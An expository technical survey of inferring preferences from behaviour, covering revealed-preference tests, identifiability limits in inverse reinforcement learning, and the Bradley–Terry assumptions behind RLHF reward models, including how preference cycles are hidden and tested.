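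The assumption of a logistic distribution doesn't matter because the scale on which we measure types is arbitrary. If we label each type by its percentile p, types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we relabel them as log(p/(1 − p)), they follow a logistic distribution, but each type still makes the same choices. Another relabelling would give a normal distribution.

The assumption becomes testable once the researcher fixes the scale in advance, for example by using a standard formula for risk aversion and assuming that its coefficient follows a logistic distribution. Equal steps in the coefficient must then produce equal steps in the log-odds. Suppose 20 per cent of people have a coefficient below 0 and 50 per cent have one below 1. Under the model, 80 per cent must then have one below 2. If the figure is 95 per cent, the data reject the logistic assumption on that scale. If every percentile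 still passes its own test, the data are evidence against the combination of scale and distribution but give no reason to doubt the orderings.

### Treating random utility errors as violations of GARP

Banzhaf's working paper *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (2026) applies revealed preference tests to random utility models of choices among separate options, such as rival products or environmental policies. Banzhaf criticises the usual logit models for relying on large random errors. Because each new option gets its own random term, these models assign value to adding it even if it is worse than an existing option in every respect.

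Banzhaf first tests whether each person's choices fit a utility function that depends only on the price and characteristics of the options. If they don't, he adds a separate error to the utility of each option on each occasion. Such errors can explain any choices. In one of his examples, errors with a total size of 3,661 or of only 10 can explain the same five choices with the same underlying utility function. He therefore looks for the smallest errors that make the choices consistent, much as an efficiency index measures the smallest adjustment to a shopper's budgets that would do so. He also requires the errors to be unrelated, on average, to the options' observed characteristics.

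Banzhaf applied the method to a survey that asked people in the southern Appalachians to choose between plans for restoring streams, forests and bird populations damaged by acid rain. The method could explain about 97 per cent of the observations without any error. The average error was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a logit model that allowed tastes to vary between households. For one set of improvements, the logit model gave a value of $49 per household, whereas Banzhaf's method gave only a range for the average, from $44 to $210.

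The method finds the smallest errors that could explain the choices. The true errors may be larger, so the gap between $0.75 and $75 does not show that the households were almost free of error. The 97 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how well households choosing at random would have done.

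## Inferring a reward function when the person's rationality is unknown

Most of the methods described so far treat a choice as an attempt to get the best available option. They allow for slips and changes of mind, but assume that a person picks better options more often than worse ones. Some machine learning researchers have asked what anyone could infer about her preferences without that assumption.

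### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to everything that can happen, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but much harder to write for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead tries to infer the reward function from a record of behaviour.

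Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for what the person does in each state. Let Q(s, a) be the highest total discounted reward she can expect after taking action a in state s. If she is perfectly rational, she always takes an action with the highest Q. Many researchers allow for mistakes by assuming that she takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β measures how reliably she chooses actions with high Q. This is the logit rule with Q in place of utility, and they call it Boltzmann rationality.

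Economists have a similar method, dynamic discrete choice, for decisions that affect later ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine learning researchers arrived separately at closely related formulas, and that both assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Economists explain apparent randomness by supposing that the person knows things the researcher cannot see. They mainly want to forecast the effects of untried policies, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark, while machine learning researchers want to train machines.

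In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A reward function can be useful in this way without describing what travellers want, because one that favours their habitual routes will also predict their trips well.

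### Ambiguity that new environments can remove

Even if a person chooses perfectly, a reward of zero in every state fits anything she does, just as a constant utility function rationalises any purchases. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that further experiments can remove from the ambiguity they cannot.

Experiments cannot detect a change of scale, which is harmless because it alters only the reward's units and zero point. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 lead to the same best actions in every environment. Experiments also cannot rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the right reward, up to a change of scale, only when the true reward is not constant.

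Other ambiguities come from observing behavior in too few environments. Suppose an animal in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way. An experimenter can move the walls so that the shortest path to x no longer passes through y, and see whether the animal detours to y. She can also vary the distances to find out how much it likes y compared with x.

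If the experimenter can set up any environment she likes, Amin and Singh show how to recover the whole reward function in two stages:

1. Offer choices between pairs of states until the best and the worst are known.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the two are equally attractive.

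The state's reward is then 1 − α, on a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. A single environment can contain such a choice for every state, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

Real experimenters have less control. In simulations with mazes of 100 squares, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. When they observed the simulated agent in only one maze, even the best of their estimates was wrong by more than 5 for some square. They identified the rewards effectively by choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

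All this assumes the agent never makes a mistake. If it does, its choices in different mazes may conflict, and constant rewards may be the only ones that fit them all.

### A planner and a reward

Suppose a woman takes the cake whenever someone offers it to her. At least three explanations fit:

| How she turns rewards into actions | What cake is worth to her |
|---|---|
| She does whatever gives her the most reward. | 1 |
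| She does whatever gives her the least reward. | −1 |
| She takes the cake out of habit, whatever it is worth. | 0 |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy, including her reasoning, biases and mistakes. If p is the planner and R the reward function, her policy is p(R). An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both p and R from it.

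Armstrong and Mindermann first prove a no-free-lunch theorem: for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible state, so observing the person in new mazes cannot help. In Amin and Singh's experiments, each maze ruled out some rewards only because the agent was known to choose perfectly.

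A machine that acts for someone without knowing her reward function cannot make itself safe by being cautious. Suppose serving her cake and withholding it can each be worth anything from −1 to 1. Either choice may then leave her 2 worse off than the other would, and tossing a coin may still leave her 1 worse off on average than the better choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalises this. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

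The ambiguity also makes it hard to recognise manipulation. Suppose someone sees a misleading advertisement and buys the product. She may be rational and want it, or the advertisement may have made her act against her preferences. Her purchase fits both explanations, and a machine that assumes the first may infer that showing her such advertisements helps her.

### The preference for simple explanations

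Any finite set of measurements fits infinitely many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. We might hope to dismiss the cake-hating minimiser for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has five steps:

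1. Any planner and reward that explain a policy also produce it, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into a pair that explains nothing. One such pair has zero reward and a planner that always produces the policy. Another has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
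3. These empty pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. The pair that we would consider reasonable, with the person's actual biases and values, is more complex.
5. Reversing the sign of any reward, and making the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot tell a person's values from their exact opposites.

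They prove the third and fifth steps for programming languages in which these basic operations are short. They only conjecture the fourth.

Other measures of simplicity run into similar problems. If we count running time as well as length, the planner that ignores the reward is still about as fast as the policy. If we require only the reward to be simple, the simplest reward is zero. If we require the planner and reward to be about equally complex, an empty pair can still qualify by using one trick in some states and the other in the rest.

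### How well the premises hold up

The argument assumes that we can observe only behaviour, which includes everything the person would say in answer to any question, but not what goes on in her head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure she follows, we would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. We can do this for a computer program if the labels in its code mean what they appear to mean, but for a human brain we would first have to discover which activity represents the cards.

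The theorem also counts every function from rewards to policies as a planner, even psychologically implausible ones such as the minimiser. We have good reason to dismiss the minimiser, since presumably no living creature systematically seeks what it hates, but that reason comes from our beliefs about minds, not from the woman's behaviour. We might try to justify it by arguing that natural selection favours planners that achieve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann reply to a related proposal that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

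The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because a small difference in complexity can make a large difference in probability. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. If the reversed pair needs ten more bits than the true one, it is about a thousand times less probable, even though a programmer would call the two equally complex. But the true pair could instead be the longer one, and simplicity would then favour the reversed pair just as strongly.

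The conjecture in the fourth step is the most doubtful part. The shortest program for the woman's behaviour may be one that runs her actual planner on her actual reward. The true pair would then be about as simple as the empty ones, and choosing the simplest pair would produce a tie instead of a wrong answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann give two main reasons to doubt this. First, human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include such facts and specify how much of each price was a mistake. Second, judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between people and between cultures, and some people changed their minds about Allais's gambles after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

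The second reason shows that judgements of rationality vary, which matters if the reasonable pair is whatever people judge it to be. Mentalists such as Dietrich and List could reply that a person's preferences are facts about her mind, regardless of how others judge them. The true pair might then be simpler than people's opinions about it, but an observer would still need something besides behaviour to find it.

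### Why economists can get a contradiction

Economists who test GARP fix the planner in advance by assuming that the shopper buys the best bundle she can afford. No locally non-satiated ordering fits shopper A's purchases under that assumption, but any ordering can fit them if the planner is allowed to vary. For example, if the planner always spends four fifths of the budget on the more expensive good, her purchases fit both the utility function xy and its negative, −xy.

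Shopper B passed the test, but she would have bought the same bundles if all her preferences were reversed and she always chose the worst option available. A GARP violation refutes the joint assumption that a shopper has a preference ordering and maximises it, but a pass doesn't show that she is maximising, or whether she prefers the bundles she chose to those she rejected.

A researcher who infers a reward function loses even this limited chance of finding that the choices contradict the axioms. Any reward function, like a utility function, implies a complete and transitive ordering, and an unrestricted planner can account for every cycle in the person's choices. A Cobb–Douglas fit couldn't reveal a contradiction either, for a similar reason.

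### Errors in the assumed planner

In practice researchers assume a planner and hope that it is accurate enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the planner are harmless, given unlimited data. They first ask when the inferred reward is sure to rank all policies correctly:

| Assumed planner | Harmless errors |
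|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy, which trades reward against keeping actions unpredictable | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

A wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Someone who values tea 2 units above coffee and has β = 1 chooses exactly like someone who values it 1 unit above coffee and has β = 2. If we need only the best policies and not a full ranking, we can assume Boltzmann rationality even when the person follows a different planner, as long as that planner takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

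*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a further reason for optimism. If the experts' behaviour in every environment fits a reward close to their true one, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the experts do. This covers someone who is slightly wrong about the goal of a task, but many biases do not amount to pursuing a slightly different goal.

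Errors about the discount factor can do far more damage. Suppose a woman chooses between two rooms and leaves one step later. Entering the left room is worth 1 to her and entering the right room 0. A second reward function adds a bonus of 900 for entering the right room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 900 when she chooses, so it cancels the bonus and she would still choose the left room. A researcher who assumes 0.9 therefore cannot tell the two reward functions apart from her choices. If her discount factor is really 0.89, the penalty counts as only 890, and the second reward function makes the right room worth 10, although she prefers the left.

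A mistake about the consequences of actions can have the same effect. Suppose a reward function adds 1,000 whenever a commuter's bus is on time and subtracts 1,000 whenever it is late. These terms cancel on average if the bus is on time half the time, but if it is on time 51 per cent of the time, they add a spurious 20 to the value of catching it.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all three standard planners, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. With any such error, one cannot guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, and 0.5 is already very large.

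These are worst cases. In the example of the two rooms, a smaller error in the discount factor would require a larger bonus and charge, and a method that favours modest rewards would avoid rewards that large. Skalse and Abate discuss such restrictions and report that most of their analysis carries over, but they call their results on typical cases preliminary. They also prove that tiny changes in a person's observed policy can cause large errors, but they concede that the proof concerns only people who are nearly indifferent between everything.

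Experiments suggest that better models do help. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who tried a range of models from behavioural psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they shrank as the model became more accurate. Other researchers found that being wrong about which options the person was choosing from can be catastrophic.

### The unused gym membership

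All three standard planners discount exponentially, with the same factor for every step. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, often fits people's choices better. Someone who discounts this way can change her mind merely because time passes.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

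Her choice depends on how she deals with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated one foresees that she would not use it and goes straight home.

Suppose a researcher observes the naive person and assumes that she discounts exponentially and never makes mistakes. Since she pays for a membership and then goes home, he must conclude that she doesn't mind paying and that exercise isn't worth the effort to her. A machine acting on his estimate might buy her more memberships and leave her at home. With her true rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, buying the membership and exercising would have been worth 8.9 to her.

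Using the correct planner does not fully solve the problem. This woman gives half weight to a reward one step away, so adding a bonus of 500 now and a charge of 1,000 at the next step to her reward function does not change her behaviour. Under exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9, the two amounts add up to −400 instead of cancelling. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment of limited length, unless the two ways of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. In such environments, even unlimited observations of a hyperbolic discounter do not show what she should do if she discounted exponentially.

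A machine could avoid this ambiguity by discounting the future as she does, but its choices would then also reverse over time, as hers did. Someone has to decide whether the machine should serve the preferences she had when she bought the membership or those she had when she went home, because her behaviour is evidence for both.

### People who learn and records with gaps

An assumed planner can also fail by treating a person's policy as fixed, as earlier attempts to model human mistakes did. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. A newcomer to a city may try three bad cafés before finding a good one, and a method that expects a fixed policy could wrongly infer that she likes bad coffee.

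Records may also omit what the person saw. A doctor who withholds a standard drug may have noticed something that nobody wrote down, and her decision then looks like a mistake or an odd preference. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions appear optimal. This measure resembles an efficiency index and has a similar limitation, because finding a small change that could make the doctor's decision appear optimal does not show that she saw something missing from the record.

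### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to include known biases in the model of how the person plans. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. This works only for biases that the researcher has thought of and has decided to treat as biases rather than preferences. For example, a man who always eats dessert first may be impatient, or he may prefer that order.

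**Learning the planner from known rewards.** If we know what people want in some tasks, we can learn their planner from how they act in those tasks, then use it to infer what they want in others. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a two-step method like this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that it has significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that people plan the same way in both kinds of task, which is doubtful if, for example, they are careful about money but careless about what they eat.

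A deeper difficulty is how we know any rewards at all. Suppose we pay the woman who takes cake a pound for every red token she picks, and she picks only red ones. We might conclude that she pursues what she likes, and so likes cake. But she would pick the same tokens if she hated money and always did what she liked least. The experiment can distinguish these explanations only if we already accept that she likes money.

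**Normative assumptions.** Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such starting point is unavoidable. They use "normative assumptions" to mean beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, when observation alone cannot supply them. People clearly have such beliefs, since they judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. One plausible assumption is that a choice somebody regrets was probably a mistake. Researchers can check whether most people accept the verdicts that such an assumption leads to, but not whether those verdicts are true. Where people disagree, as they do about Allais's gambles, someone has to choose whose assumptions to build in.

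Such assumptions need not be detailed. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, with enough data, will suffice to infer the rest. One method they call promising starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Because of that starting point, the method is unlikely to arrive at a planner that minimises reward, although such a planner would fit the data equally well.

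**Asking people.** If we ask the woman whether she likes cake, her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses her wishes would reverse her answer too. We can learn from it only if we assume that she knows what she likes and tries to say so. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and nearly everyone makes it in ordinary conversation. It is not always safe, because changing the order of survey questions can change what people say they value.

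Questions can also direct attention to something a person has neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks for more, targeted at particular features of the task. The method assumes that the same reward lies behind the first and the later demonstrations, but gives each set its own reliability parameter for each feature, whereas most methods would treat all the demonstrations as equally careful. If someone carries a cup over a laptop the first time and around it when asked about the laptop, the robot can attribute the difference to attention. But the question may instead have changed what she wants, or she may be trying to please whoever asked. The researchers set the reliability levels using simulated human feedback, so they still have to show that real people's attention changes as the method assumes.

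## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Chatbot developers also learn what people want by showing them two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They then use many such judgements to train the language model that writes the answers. The usual method fits a formula that implies a complete and transitive ordering of the answers, so it can hide violations of the axioms, as a Cobb–Douglas fit can.

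### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single number, its score. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x.
3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

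The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the logit rule to pairs. The probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

P(y ≻ z | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, z)))).

Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance. Training looks for the scores that minimise the loss

L = −Σ log P(chosen answer ≻ rejected answer | x),

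where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the chosen answer scores 1 more than the rejected one, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores 1 less, the comparison adds 1.31. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this amounts to fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood.

Like any utility function, the scores satisfy both preference axioms, whatever the annotators chose. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one set of scores, and that the log-odds of choosing y over z depend only on the difference between the scores of y and z. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets of human preferences rarely let annotators report indifference. Annotators therefore have little chance to contradict completeness.

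Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Let π₀ be the original language model and β the strength of the penalty in the third step. The best model π that this step could produce multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

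The last term cancels when we subtract one score from another, so we can put the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then train the language model directly on the comparisons, using its own probabilities to compute the scores. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* point out that economists use the same method in dynamic discrete choice, where differences in log choice probabilities reveal differences in value. DPO avoids training a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the axioms that come with it.

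### A cycle that the scores hide

Suppose annotators compare three answers a, b and c to one prompt, each pair equally often. They choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. Let d₁ = r(a) − r(b), d₂ = r(b) − r(c) and d₃ = r(c) − r(a). These three gaps add up to zero.

A comparison of a and b adds log(1 + exp(−d₁)) to the loss when a wins, and d₁ more than that when b wins, which happens a third of the time. The other two pairs work the same way. The expected loss from one comparison of each pair is therefore

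log(1 + exp(−d₁)) + log(1 + exp(−d₂)) + log(1 + exp(−d₃)) + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3.

The last term is zero, and it was the only one that depended on how often each answer won. The other terms curve upwards, so their sum is smallest when the three gaps are equal. The gaps must then all be zero, so the best-fitting scores are equal.

Annotators who tossed a coin for every pair would produce the same scores and the same average loss of log 2 (about 0.69) per comparison. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the three answers were equally good. With DPO, the trained model would keep the relative probabilities that the original model gave the three answers.

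Comparing some pairs more often than others can even create a ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If annotators compared a with b ten times as often as either other pair, the best-fitting scores would be about 0.29 for a, 0 for c and −0.29 for b. The model would rank a first and predict that c beats a 43 per cent of the time, although c actually wins two times in three.

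### The odds around a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a over b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). If we multiply the odds around a cycle, the scores cancel:

odds(a over b) × odds(b over c) × odds(c over a) = exp(0) = 1.

In our example each of the odds is 2, so their product is 8, and no scores can reproduce these odds. Conversely, scores that fit exactly exist if every pair has a known win rate strictly between 0 and 1 and the product is 1 for every three answers. We can give one answer a score of 0 and every other answer its log-odds of beating that one.

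A product other than 1 refutes the Bradley–Terry model but does not necessarily mean that preferences form a cycle. Suppose a beats b by 4 to 1, b beats c by 4 to 1, and a beats c by only 2 to 1. The product is again 4 × 4 × ½ = 8, yet the majorities rank a above b above c. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split such preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Here the cyclic part is the same size as in the first example, but the part due to scores is large enough to preserve the order. Judging transitivity therefore requires checking the direction of the majorities as well as the product.

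### Which datasets allow the check

A researcher needs comparisons of all three pairs to calculate the product for three answers. If annotators see only two answers to each prompt, there is no cycle to check, and suitable scores can match any win rate between 0 and 1. The researcher also needs repeated judgements of each pair, because a single judgement gives almost no information about the odds. In our example, she would need roughly 25 judgements of each pair to have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a product of 1 at the 5 per cent level. If each answer beat the next only 55 per cent of the time, she would need about 260.

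Few public datasets come close. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones, PRISM and Anthropic's HH. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison. The largest dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous language models.

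| Dataset | Judgements | Obstacle to the check |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 comparisons, one annotator per prompt | No repeated judgements |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons, one annotator per prompt | In the opening turn annotators rate answers on a scale of 1 to 100, and ratings cannot form a cycle |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, at least ten annotators for 2,582 of the prompts | Annotators pick one answer out of four, which does not show how they rank the other three |
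| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons, four annotators each | Four judgements are too few to estimate the odds |
| Chatbot Arena log | 1.8 million votes on 129 models | The same models meet repeatedly, but usually with different prompts |

*Whose Gold?* (2026) also reports that datasets rarely keep individual annotators' labels. Researchers who rank chess players face a related problem, since most pairs of players never meet. According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), these missing pairings make it hard to reject even weak forms of transitivity in most real records.

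### How well Bradley–Terry fits Arena votes

The Arena log can be used to check models, though not individual answers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, compared the odds between two models in direct votes with the odds implied by their results against other models. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, but their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. The direct odds are 1.83 and the implied odds 1.52, so the product around the cycle is about 1.2 instead of 1.

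The pattern holds across related models. Compared with votes between unrelated models, the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied (95 per cent interval 1.20 to 1.76). The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed differences in the same direction.

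Bakshi and colleagues relate this to the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Two nearly identical models differ in only a few details, so the better one beats the other more reliably than its results against other models would suggest. A mixture of voters or prompts could have a similar effect. Even if every vote on a given prompt followed the Bradley–Terry model, win rates averaged over many prompts need not follow it.

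The violation is in the size of the odds, and there is little sign of cycles. Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a model that allows cycles, and it predicted new votes almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined triples in which one model won most of its votes against a second and the second won most against a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order for 77 per cent of the triples in Arena data. Some of the other 23 per cent may be cycles, but some may contain pairs with too few votes to show the true majority.

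These results do not carry over directly to reward models, which score an answer to a particular prompt. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries of 21,462 texts, about eight comparisons per text. When the same model wrote both summaries, the log-odds were 1.17 times as large as expected, but in the data used for training the ratio was only 1.02, with an interval that included 1. They consider the question unresolved.

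### One person's cycle or a group's

Annotators who each have a transitive ranking can together produce our example, as Condorcet's three voters do. A group of intransitive annotators can also produce it, if two thirds of them prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the other third prefer b to a, c to b and a to c. If each annotator judges only one pair, we can't tell the two groups apart from their records.

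*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify the different types of annotator who made them, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

Pooling people's preferences can easily produce cycles. If three people each rank three answers at random, majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6 per cent of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. It proves the same kind of bound when some answers are more popular than others. In both cases, the cycle can occur anywhere among the answers and need not include the best ones.

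Annotators differ in what they want. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Within every country, people differed widely in whether they preferred answers expressing traditional or secular values, and answers stressing security or self-expression. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns against treating disagreement between annotators as mere measurement error. Pooling opposed preferences can damage a reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on such mixtures tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting.

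People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. In 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, the participants preferred the same answer both times. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74 per cent) than slightly better (59 per cent).

If these people had fixed preferences and made independent errors at a constant rate, 68 per cent agreement would mean an error rate of 20 per cent. Someone with a fixed ranking who erred that often and judged each pair once would produce a cycle in 16 per cent of triples, compared with 25 per cent for someone who chose by tossing a coin. A few cycles from one annotator are therefore weak evidence against transitivity.

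Reports of cycles in judgements of answers often concern machines. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 to 15.3 per cent of cases when language models acted as judges. Those rates do not measure how often people's judgements form cycles, and a judge with transitive preferences and an error rate of 20 per cent would produce cycles at a higher rate than any of them.

One person's preferences can also form a cycle because the person switches criteria between comparisons. In an example from *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), an annotator prefers sentence A to B and B to C because of their grammar, but prefers C to A because C is more fluent. Each criterion may still give a transitive ranking. Whether this counts as intransitivity depends on whether the researcher asked about grammar or about overall quality.

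### What a separate test would need

To test annotators' preferences, a researcher would have to keep individual records and ask the same person to compare all three pairs of three answers to the same prompt. The annotator would have to judge each pair several times, with enough other questions in between that she doesn't remember her earlier choice. The researcher could then use Birnbaum's method to see whether the annotator produces more cycles than errors alone would. Asking about one criterion at a time would show whether a cycle depends on switching criteria.

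*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable comparison, although its subjects are language models choosing between films. It compares the number of cycles in their choices with the numbers that coin tosses and a fitted Bradley–Terry model would produce on the same pairs.

Finding too few cycles to reject transitivity does not show that it holds. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) takes a violation, instead of transitivity, as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it supports transitive majorities. The test assumes independent judgements and the same number of them for every pair. If there are three answers and the better one in each pair wins exactly 60 per cent of the time, Toyoda's formula gives a rejection at the 5 per cent level only with about 105 judgements of each pair. One person could hardly give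 that many independent judgements of the same answers, so the test suits groups better than individuals.

Testing completeness requires different questions. In MultiPref, 26 per cent of the annotations were ties, but a tie may mean that two answers are equally good or that the annotator cannot compare them. To distinguish these cases, the researcher could slightly improve one answer, as with the café's better tea, perhaps by correcting a spelling mistake. If the annotator prefers the corrected version to the original but still says that each ties with the other answer, the tie was not ordinary indifference. She may be unable to compare the answers, or the improvement may be too small to notice when she compares such different answers.

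### Alternatives to Bradley–Terry

**General preference models** score a pair of answers together, so preferences no longer have to be transitive. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that each answer gets a list of numbers instead of a single score, and that swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the result. To reproduce our example, we can place a, b and c evenly around a circle and set the log-odds of one answer over another to 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so each answer beats the next one around the circle with log-odds of 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1.

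A preference model that does not assume transitivity still assumes completeness, since it gives a probability for every pair, and it still assumes that a fixed set of numbers describes all annotators. It also needs more data because, as Benavoli and Azzimonti point out, it has to learn transitivity where it holds. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, then tested a general preference model on them. Because the cycles were constructed, success on that test shows that the model can represent cycles but is not evidence that annotators' preferences contain them.

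**Nash learning from human feedback.** When preferences form a cycle, no answer is best, so developers need another goal for training. Rémi Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two language models, won by the model whose answer people prefer. The solution is a mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. In our example, the mixture gives a, b and c a third of the time each.

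This assumes that win rates are the right thing to maximise, rather than assuming a common score. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer a to b and those are the only two answers, the solution always gives a, ignoring the other 49 per cent and how strongly anyone feels.

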